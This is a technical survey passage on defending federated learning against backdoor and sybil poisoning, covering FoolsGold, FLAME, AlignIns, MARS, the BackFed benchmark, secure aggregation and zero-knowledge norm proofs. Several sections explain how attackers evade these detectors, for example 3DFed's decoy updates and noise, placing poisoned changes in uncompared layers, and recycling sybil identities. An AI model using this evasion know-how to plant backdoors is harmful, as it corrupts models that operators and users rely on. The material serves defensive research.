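The indicative-feature filter can make this attack much weaker or slightly stronger, depending on where the attacker puts ζ. A hard filter that drops the parameters containing ζ leaves only the shared part, and both sybils lose all their weight. With soft weighting, let q be the importance of the parameters containing ζ, relative to those containing the poisoned part. Two sybils then retain

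h = 1 / √(1 + 0.45 / q).

For q = 0.01, this is 15% of M. This result depends on the norm bound, because without it the sybils could lengthen ζ enough to make up for its low importance. But if the attacker can put ζ in parameters ten times as important as the poisoned ones, each sybil retains 98% of M.

FoolsGold doesn't compare the inner layers of a deep network, so sybils can put their poisoned changes there. To avoid looking similar to each other, they need only a tiny pair of opposite changes in the output layer, which leaves almost the full norm bound for the poisoned changes.

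### FoolsGold with Multi-Krum

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with Multi-Krum on MNIST, against five label-flipping sybils and a sixth malicious client using model replacement. Multi-Krum alone removed the model-replacement update, but the sybils overpowered the honest clients. FoolsGold alone stopped the sybils but not the sixth client. Fung and colleagues found that the two rules together stopped both attacks and did not interfere with each other. They did not test FoolsGold with norm clipping.

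In the test combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, Multi-Krum discarded one client per round (f = 1). Multi-Krum normally requires the operator to know how many sybils there are, but here FoolsGold handles the sybil group. The operator still has to know how many attackers act alone, and the test used the correct number.

Multi-Krum also discards a client when nobody is attacking, and that client may be the only one with data for some class. Clipping would only shorten its update. The test covered only a lone attacker with a conspicuous update. A lone client that trains normally on poisoned data sends an update of ordinary length, which neither Multi-Krum nor clipping is sure to stop.

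### Clustering by direction

Later defences combine size and direction checks in a single procedure. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, start from the observation that a backdoored model can differ from honest ones in direction, in length or in neither. FLAME has a step for each case:

1. The server computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of client models and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without being told how many to expect. It discards models that point away from the main group.
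2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length.
3. It averages them and adds random noise to remove whatever backdoor is left.

Noise strong enough to remove a backdoor by itself would badly damage performance on the main task, but the first two steps reduce the amount needed. Nguyen and colleagues derive a noise level that they prove is sufficient, rather than choosing one by experiment as Sun and colleagues did, so the server doesn't need examples of poisoned data.

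Some defenses let the number of clusters vary because a fixed number is easy to exploit. If the server always forms two clusters, an attacker who inserts two or more different backdoors can probably get some of the backdoored models grouped with the honest ones.

Like Krum, FLAME trusts the dense group and rejects outliers, so it needs attackers to control fewer than half of the clients.

FLAME also compares whole models rather than updates, which makes its direction check sensitive to size. Suppose the shared model has length 50 and all updates are perpendicular to it and to one another. If two clients have updates of length 2, their models have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If a third client boosts its update to length 60, its model has a similarity of only 0.64 to each of theirs. Clipping before the comparison would remove much of that difference, so the order of the steps matters in FLAME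 even within one round.

Nguyen and colleagues report that FLAME removed backdoors with a negligible loss of accuracy in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection for connected devices. They accept that it can't detect every backdoored model, because an attacker controls both the angle and the length of its own model. The clustering is meant to catch only models with a strong effect, and removing the other backdoors depends on the noise. *Hammer and Anvil* later combined the noise with fine-tuning on clean data.

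### A finer measure of direction

A small malicious change may barely affect the cosine similarity of an update with millions of parameters. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, CVPR 2025) adds a more detailed test, AlignIns, which measures each update in two ways.

The overall measure is the cosine similarity between the update and the current shared model. For the detailed measure, the server finds whether most clients' updates raise or lower each parameter. It then takes the 30% of parameters that a client changed most and calculates the share of those changes whose sign matches the majority. If those changes are +0.9, −0.7 and +0.4, and most clients raised all three parameters, the client's score is 2/3.

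For both measures, the server subtracts the median over all clients from each client's value and divides by the standard deviation. By default, it discards any client that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either measure. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them. Neither measure depends on an update's length, so clipping first would not change which clients pass. Xu and colleagues clip after filtering so that the median length is more likely to come from honest clients.

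One experiment compared AlignIns with FoolsGold and other defences, using 20 clients with IID data, four of them malicious. The table shows the attack success rate when half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. In the fixed-trigger attack, every malicious client used the same complete trigger.

| Data and attack | FedAvg | FoolsGold | AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 67.6% | 68.8% | 2.2% |
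| CIFAR-10, split trigger (DBA) | 70.4% | 60.7% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 79.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, fixed trigger | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, split trigger (DBA) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Neurotoxin | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.5% |

FoolsGold failed against four clients that shared a trigger, which is close to the case it was designed for. The sybils probably did not stand out, because half of their data was clean and IID data makes all clients' updates similar. FoolsGold did stop Neurotoxin, which confines all malicious updates to the same rarely changed parameters and may have made them unusually alike.

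In an ablation, AlignIns depended on clipping much more with non-IID data than with IID data. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with the fixed trigger, the attack succeeded 94% of the time when the server used only the sign measure and 78% with only the cosine measure. Using both measures reduced the success rate to 47%, and adding clipping reduced it to 1.7%. On IID data, the two measures held it to 2.0% without clipping. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from clipping to better detection. Clipping comes after filtering, so it can affect detection only in later rounds, by changing the model that clients train from.

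The default filter is strict. If honest clients' scores followed a normal distribution, about 32% would fail each test, and 53% would fail at least one if the tests were independent. The filter did little harm in the IID experiment, where accuracy without an attack was 88.6%, compared with 89.5% for FedAvg. A client with unusual data might still lose its influence in most rounds without affecting overall accuracy.

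The robustness proof also requires fewer than about a third of the clients to be malicious, a stricter condition than FLAME's.

### Looking for the backdoor itself

All these detectors use statistics that an attacker can compute and adjust for its own updates. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes how an existing attack, 3DFed, does this. Its clients keep their models close to the shared one, add noise to make them differ from one another, and send decoy updates that look more suspicious than the poisoned ones. They also plant an indicator in their updates to find out whether the server accepted them, and adapt if it didn't.

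Wan and colleagues measured the updates in a round with four 3DFed attackers and 16 honest clients. The malicious updates could be shorter than honest ones, so a norm bound would not have affected them. Their cosine similarity to one another was about −0.08, well below the 0.38 limit for full weight calculated above, while two of the honest clients had a similarity of 0.77. A version of FoolsGold that compared these updates would have given the attackers full weight and might have removed the honest pair.

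MARS therefore tries to measure how much backdoor a model contains. Wan and colleagues define a neuron's backdoor energy as the average difference between its output on clean images and its output on the same images with the trigger added. The server has neither the images nor the trigger, so MARS uses an upper limit on this energy instead.

This limit uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For a neuron that only adds up weighted inputs, the constant is the length of the weight vector, so weights of (3, 4) give 5. The limit is the product of the neuron's own constant, the constants of the earlier layers, and the average size of the change the trigger makes to an image. Only the neuron's own constant differs between neurons in the same layer, so MARS uses it as the energy. The server can calculate it from the model alone.

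The server keeps the highest 5% of the energies in each layer, on the assumption that a backdoor involves only a few neurons, and joins them into one list per client. It then clusters the lists by Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed regardless of their order. For example, the lists (5, 1) and (1, 5) are about 5.7 apart in Euclidean distance, but their Wasserstein distance is 0. Ignoring order is useful because two backdoored models may use different neurons for the same purpose.

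MARS's threat model allows a majority of clients to be attackers, as FoolsGold's does. High energy is meant to indicate a backdoor, so the server doesn't have to trust the larger group. Wan and colleagues report that MARS withstood 3DFed and other recent attacks and clearly outperformed earlier defences.

The simplified energy is still only a proxy. It leaves out the data and the trigger, so a high value shows that a neuron is sensitive, not that it is malicious. An attacker who knows the rule could penalize large Lipschitz constants during training, much as 3DFed already limits the distance from the shared model. The derivation also assumes that the trigger changes the input, so it doesn't obviously cover backdoors on unaltered rare inputs, such as the Southwest planes.

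### One benchmark for all

Most of these results come from the designers of each defence, who chose their own attacks and settings. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common benchmark to make such results comparable and reports errors in earlier experiments. For example, the official code for the A3FL attack allowed impossible pixel values, and correcting this made the attack significantly weaker. The original Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

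In the main tests, attackers controlled 10% of the clients and poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each batch. Each malicious client had its own data. In each round, the server randomly chose 10 of 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST. Training started from an already accurate model and continued for a while with the defence and no attack. The attack then ran for 300 rounds, and the table gives its average success rate over the last 30. IBA, like A3FL, is an attack that optimises its trigger.

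| Data and attack | FedAvg | Norm clipping | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, split trigger | 37.8% | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FEMNIST, fixed trigger | 65.2% | 66.9% | 98.3% |
| FEMNIST, split trigger | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
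| FEMNIST, rare inputs | 91.6% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| FEMNIST, A3FL | 60.1% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| FEMNIST, IBA | 97.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

Neither defence stopped the fixed trigger, and FoolsGold made it more successful on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, an average round would include one malicious client, so FoolsGold would often have no other attacker's update to match it with. A difference in effective learning rates may also explain part of the increase. The fixed-trigger backdoor was stronger under FoolsGold than under FedAvg, but it stayed above 50% success for only 30 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 263 under FedAvg. Dao and colleagues observed the same pattern of faster learning and faster forgetting when they raised FedAvg's server learning rate.

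FoolsGold's best result, a 14.5% attack success rate on rare inputs, is less reassuring because the rate reached 92.3% at one point. The benchmark also offers some evidence on whether splitting a trigger helps an attacker evade FoolsGold, since the fixed and split triggers had the same number of pixels. Splitting did not help in this benchmark, where the attackers took part at random. Dao and colleagues found that the split trigger worked better when the attackers took part together.

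Clipping was far more effective when the malicious clients attacked in a single round with boosted updates. It reduced the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on the handwriting data. The success rate under FoolsGold was 100% on both datasets. The results confirm that FoolsGold needs a size check, but Dao and colleagues did not test the two together.

FLAME did no better against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time. Only 4.1% of the updates it discarded were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of updates would be malicious on average, so discarding updates at random would have been more accurate. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings and that their implementation may contain errors, so another version might do better.

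Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10. It reduced the fixed trigger's success rate to 12.2%, but the server had the exact number of malicious updates in every round. Even with that information, IBA succeeded 100% of the time. As with DOPA, part of that success did not depend on poisoned updates, because IBA's trigger worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any client sent a poisoned update. BackFed has no results for AlignIns or MARS.

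Dao and colleagues also trained models from scratch on FEMNIST without any attack. Accuracy was 74.8% with FedAvg, 73.3% with norm clipping and only 10.2% with FoolsGold. But in Xu and colleagues' test on IID CIFAR-10, FoolsGold matched FedAvg at 89.5%. FoolsGold's rescaling probably explains the difference, because it protects honest clients only when they are about equally alike, as they are with IID data. FEMNIST writers produce many of the same characters in different handwriting, so some clients are much more alike than others, and FoolsGold may have trained on only the few least typical writers in each round.

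## Secure aggregation, client sampling and identity

FoolsGold, norm clipping and the newer detectors all require the server to read each client's update. This access puts privacy at risk, and *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct a client's training data from the gradients it sends. Secure aggregation guards against such attacks by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates, but it also hides the lengths that norm clipping measures and the directions that FoolsGold compares.

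### Masks that cancel

In the usual form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. In this one-parameter example, all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 4 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Mask shared by 1 and 2 | −37 | +37 | | 0 |
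| Mask shared by 1 and 3 | −62 | | +62 | 0 |
| Mask shared by 2 and 3 | | −15 | +15 | 0 |
| Number sent | 5 | 29 | 79 | 13 |

The three numbers add up to 113, or 13 modulo 100, which is the true sum. Each number looks random by itself. Real clients mask every parameter this way, and each pair of clients expands a short shared seed into a mask as long as the update.

If client 3 loses its connection, the other two numbers add up to 34 instead of 11, because their masks with client 3 no longer cancel. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard solution. Clients give shares of their seeds to other clients in advance, so the remaining clients can help the server rebuild the missing masks. Each client also adds a mask of its own, which the others help remove only if its update has arrived. Without this second mask, a server could pretend that client 3 had dropped out, rebuild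 its shared masks and read its update.

Masking prevents the server from using norm bounding or FoolsGold in their plain form. The length of a masked update doesn't reveal the length of the real one, and two clones with identical updates send masked updates that look unrelated. The server could clip the sum, but that would shrink honest and boosted updates by the same factor and leave the attacker's share unchanged. If the server instead asks clients to clip their own updates, an attacker can ignore the request.

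### Proving that an update is short

A norm bound involves only one client's update and a public number, M. A client can therefore use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the server that its update is within the bound, without revealing anything else about the update. A client can't prove its FoolsGold weight this way, because the weight depends on other clients' hidden updates.

RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, works as follows:

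1. The client rounds each parameter of its update to a whole number of, for example, 8 or 16 bits.
2. It sends a commitment to each number, which hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later. For a number w with mask r, the commitment is the pair (gʷhʳ, gʳ), where g and h are public.
3. It proves that every number lies within a permitted range.
4. It commits to the square of each number, proves that these really are the squares, and proves that they add up to less than M².
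5. The server checks the proofs and discards any update that fails. It multiplies the remaining commitments, which adds up the hidden numbers, and removes the combined mask to get the sum.

The range proof in step 3 is necessary because the arithmetic wraps around. Suppose the system works modulo 101 and M is 3. The update (10, 1) has a squared length of 101, which wraps around to 0 and would pass step 4. The range proof rejects it because 10 is greater than M. Real systems use a far larger modulus, but an attacker could choose larger numbers to match.

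The second half of each commitment, gʳ, lets the server check that the masks cancel. If they don't, the server abandons the round and starts another with different clients, so one malicious client can still waste a round.

RoFL rejects updates longer than a bound M, so honest clients must clip theirs before proving that they are within it. To choose M, the server can ask clients for the lengths of their updates and multiply the median by 1.5. Lycklama and colleagues consider the resulting loss of privacy marginal. A sybil can lie about the length of its update, but it still has to prove that the update is within the resulting bound.

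#### What the proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 parameters, creating the proof took 157 seconds on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on a machine with two. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without encryption. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client, or ten minutes for a round of 30 clients, although it can divide this work among several machines.

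On a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 parameters, one round took 21 seconds with ordinary secure aggregation and an extrapolated 2,250 seconds with proofs. When clients trained only 40,000 combined parameters, a round took 208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 86% to 82%.

A faster version limits each parameter separately instead of the update's Euclidean length. The server waits until the clients have committed to their updates, then asks for proofs about a random sample of parameters. If 0.5% of an update's parameters exceed the limit, the chance that a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them is less than 1 in 100 million. Sampling cut the proof time for 262,000 parameters from 154 seconds to 9. Sampling doesn't work for the Euclidean length, because a client could exploit the wraparound with a single unchecked number.

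Sampling can also miss an attacker who exceeds the limit in only a few entries. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues, discussing another system that checks samples, object that one or a few large entries can corrupt a model. Their objection seems strongest for untargeted attacks, since ruining a model takes less precision than planting a backdoor.

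### How other proof systems differ

Later systems mainly reduce the traffic or the number of communication rounds between server and clients. The table lists upload sizes estimated by Bell and colleagues and round counts from *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The upload sizes are for 1,000 clients, about 262,000 parameters and a limit on each parameter. Without any protection, each client would upload 0.7 megabytes.

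| System | Upload per client | Communication rounds | Response to an invalid update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | over 51 MB | 6 | discards it, but may have to abandon the round |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | 4 | removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | 7 | abandons the aggregation |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | 6 + log n | removes it |
| Armadillo | not given | 3 | removes it |

ACORN saves traffic by having each client commit to its whole update with a single 256-bit value. To prove that the update's length is at most M, the client shows that M² minus the squared length is a sum of four squares. Every non-negative whole number can be written this way, but no negative number can. If M² is 9 and the squared length is 5, the difference is 4 = 2² + 0² + 0² + 0². A squared length of 10 would leave −1, which is not a sum of squares. A separate, rougher proof rules out wraparound.

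On the same CIFAR-10 network, the Euclidean bound added only about 1% to ACORN-detect's traffic, and a round took 100 seconds, including 21 for training. The times aren't directly comparable with RoFL's because Bell and colleagues used a laptop. In ACORN-detect, one invalid proof stops the whole aggregation, so a single sybil could block every round it joins. ACORN-robust removes the offending client but needs more than ten communication rounds with 1,000 clients.

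Each extra communication round adds delay because the server has to wait for slow devices. Ma and colleagues reduce the number of rounds to three. The server first adds up the encrypted updates, and a second, much smaller aggregation then gives it the sum of the keys. This works only if malicious clients and clients that drop out together make up less than a third of the total.

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), clients check shares of one another's proofs. It took 2.4 seconds per training iteration on MNIST with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, but its traffic grows rapidly with the number of clients. EIFFeL can enforce any rule that checks a single update against public information. Such rules should include some direction checks, such as AlignIns's cosine similarity between an update and the shared model, but they don't include FoolsGold's comparison of two hidden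 updates.

Other systems have clients split each update between several servers. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) verifies in this setting that updates satisfy a Euclidean norm bound. It adds a few percent to traffic, whereas earlier methods multiplied traffic by 16 to 32.

None of these proofs limits how many clients an attacker controls. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) develops sybil attacks specifically against secure aggregation with such checks.

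### Comparing hidden updates

To run FoolsGold privately, the server has to calculate the similarity of every pair of updates without reading any of them. ABBR does this with two servers. Each client splits every parameter into two random shares and sends one to each server. For example, 7 could become 45 and 62, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Neither share alone reveals the parameter.

The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, since each adds its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Cosine similarity requires a multiplication for every parameter in every pair of updates. With 32 clients and 11 million parameters, that is about 5.5 billion multiplications per round.

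ABBR reduces this number by shortening the updates first. The servers all generate the same table of random plus and minus signs. To compute each entry of the shortened update, they apply one set of signs from the table to the parameters and add up the results. For example, the update (3, 4, 2) with the signs (+, −, +) gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. This step uses only addition and subtraction, so the servers don't need to communicate. For 32 clients, ABBR keeps 2,332 entries, which leaves about 1.2 million multiplications. The servers use the shortened updates to choose which clients to accept, then add up those clients' full updates.

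Zhang and colleagues measured the resources needed for one round of private FoolsGold for a ResNet-18 with 32 clients. The servers can do the setup before the updates arrive.

| | Full updates | Shortened updates |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | 10,653 s | 126 s |
| Time after updates arrive | 4,187 s | 7 s |
| Setup traffic | 17,039 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Traffic after updates arrive | 178 GB | 0.2 GB |

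With 128 clients, ABBR took 16 minutes in total and used about 100 gigabytes of traffic. The version with full updates exceeded the time limit of 30,000 seconds.

#### The loss of precision

Shortening changes the measured similarities slightly. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of entries so that squared distances between updates would usually be accurate to within 10%. Their theoretical bound for cosine similarity is loose. It allows a true similarity of 0.50 to come out anywhere from 0.36 to 0.67, which covers everything from full weight to no weight in FoolsGold. (The formula also seems to have two denominators swapped, and correcting it would make the range wider.)

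Typical errors should be much smaller. For random signs, the standard deviation of a measured similarity c is about (1 − c²) / √k, where k is the number of entries. For c = 0.5 and k = 2,332, this is 0.016, which would change a client's FoolsGold weight by about 0.06.

The loss was also usually small in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, reducing k from 10,000 to 1,000 barely affected how well the filters detected malicious clients. Without an attack, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, for FLAME on CIFAR-10, and using almost twice as many entries reduced it to one point. FoolsGold accepted every malicious update even at full length, so precision was not its main problem in these tests.

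ABBR's larger drawback is that it requires trusting two servers not to pool their shares, which would let them read every update. Ma and colleagues report that industry has consistently used a single server. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit running one. A private norm bound can work with the single server that operators already have, whereas a practical private FoolsGold currently needs a second, independent one.

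### Clients that appear once

FoolsGold's update histories help only if clients return. If a service has three million clients and picks 300 at random in each of 2,000 rounds, the average client takes part 0.2 times. Even in the final round, about 82% of the selected clients have no history.

Without update histories, FoolsGold can compare only clients in the same round. If 0.1% of the accounts are sybils, each round includes 0.3 sybils on average, and about 74% of sybil updates arrive in a round with no other sybil. FoolsGold treats each of these updates as it would a lone attacker's. If 1% of the accounts are sybils, only about 5% of their updates arrive in a round with no other sybil. Random selection therefore weakens FoolsGold most against small groups of sybils.

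The server could store old updates and compare each new update with them. By the end of training, it would be comparing each new update with about 600,000 others, so honest clients would be much more likely to match one closely by chance. This would also violate FoolsGold's requirement that all clients start from the same version of the model.

A norm bound needs no history, so it limits a client's first update as strictly as its hundredth. Random client selection also helps by making attackers wait to be selected. Lycklama and colleagues tested a backdoor on rare inputs with a bound of 1.5 times the median update norm. An attacker who took part in only one round failed, but one who took part in every round reached 50% success after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. They argue that taking part so consistently would require controlling more than 1% of all clients,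 or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large service. That device estimate holds only if each client identity requires its own device.

When ten hospitals or banks take part in every round, the server has a history of 50 updates for each client after 50 rounds and only 45 pairs of clients to compare. FoolsGold's practical requirements are therefore easiest to meet in small federations, where members usually know one another and sybils are least likely. The main remaining risk there is that members with similar data will lose their weight in the aggregate.

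#### Leaving and rejoining

Sybils can also erase their histories by leaving and rejoining under new names. The noisy clones described earlier kept their full weight for five rounds and had lost all of it by the fifteenth. An attacker who replaced each account after five rounds would never lose any weight.

The server could ignore new accounts until they had taken part in 15 rounds. A hospital would have to wait only once, but in the service with three million clients, almost no honest client would ever qualify. Blocking clients whose norm proofs fail also has a weakness, since an attacker can return with a new account.

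### What a new identity costs

Both checks become less effective as an attacker adds accounts. With the bound of 1.5 times the median length, Lycklama and colleagues' backdoor on common handwritten digits almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6% of each round, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was low when up to 5% of clients were malicious and exceeded 50% when half were. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to reach such a share.

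In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that sybils are always possible without a trusted authority that certifies identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A system without such an authority can ask each participant to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computing task. This fails in two ways:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system accepts can pose as about ρ participants.
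- If participants don't all perform the task at the same time, an attacker can reuse the same resources for any number of identities.

Having existing participants vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for more.

Both weaknesses apply to federated learning. RoFL's proofs are a computing task of this kind, and the stronger machine in the tests finished about three times as fast as the weaker one, so it could do the work of three weak clients in the same time. Random selection makes the second weakness worse, because clients chosen in different rounds never have to do the work simultaneously. A central server doesn't solve this by itself, since it can run the training without knowing who owns each account.

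Secure aggregation needs protection from sybils too. In the example with three clients, anyone who controls clients 2 and 3 can subtract their updates, 7 and 2, from the total of 13 and learn that client 1 sent 4. RoFL and Armadillo assume a public key infrastructure, which ties each client's messages to a cryptographic key. This stops one client from impersonating another, but it doesn't stop one person from registering many keys.

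#### Three ways to control identity

Account verification requires something like a phone number or a payment card, which honest users can easily provide, but attackers can buy verified accounts in bulk. An adaptive attacker might need 10,000 sybils to overcome FoolsGold when 1,000 honest clients hold the targeted class, according to the earlier estimate. If a verified account cost $0.50, those accounts would cost $5,000.

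Device attestation ties an identity to a physical device. A key protected by the phone's hardware signs a statement that the phone is genuine and, on some systems, that the app is unmodified. If every sybil needed its own $100 phone, 10,000 sybils would cost $1 million. The protection is weaker if attackers can compromise existing phones or extract their keys, and requiring attestation can exclude honest users with older devices.

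Attestation also can't detect poisoned data on a genuine phone, because an attacker can enter poisoned text into an unmodified app. Lycklama and colleagues found that, under the norm bound, poisoned data alone achieved at least 60% of the backdoor success of directly manipulated updates. When the server already enforces a norm bound, attestation therefore helps mainly by making each identity more expensive.

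Gated membership, in which each organisation is checked before it joins, comes closest to Douceur's trusted authority. In the health-records study, these checks kept out every sybil but not a real hospital that poisoned its own updates. Gated membership also gives the server a reliable count of its members, which makes it easier to choose a limit on the number of attackers for rules such as Multi-Krum.

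### What operators have disclosed

In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Bonawitz and colleagues at Google describe a large deployment in which phones take part anonymously, so the service can't verify them through user accounts. It instead uses Android's attestation system to admit only genuine devices and apps, which they say gives some protection against poisoning by compromised devices. Bell and colleagues report that large deployments use secure aggregation for predictive typing.

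Google also clips updates when training Gboard's language models, but for differential privacy. If phones clip their own updates and secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server, the bound stops an attacker only if the phone runs the genuine app. Attestation enforces the norm bound indirectly by checking that it does.

Zero-knowledge norm proofs would remove that dependence, but Lycklama et al. and Bell et al. tested theirs on benchmark tasks, not in a live service. Google's 2019 account doesn't describe comparing clients' updates with one another, as FoolsGold does.
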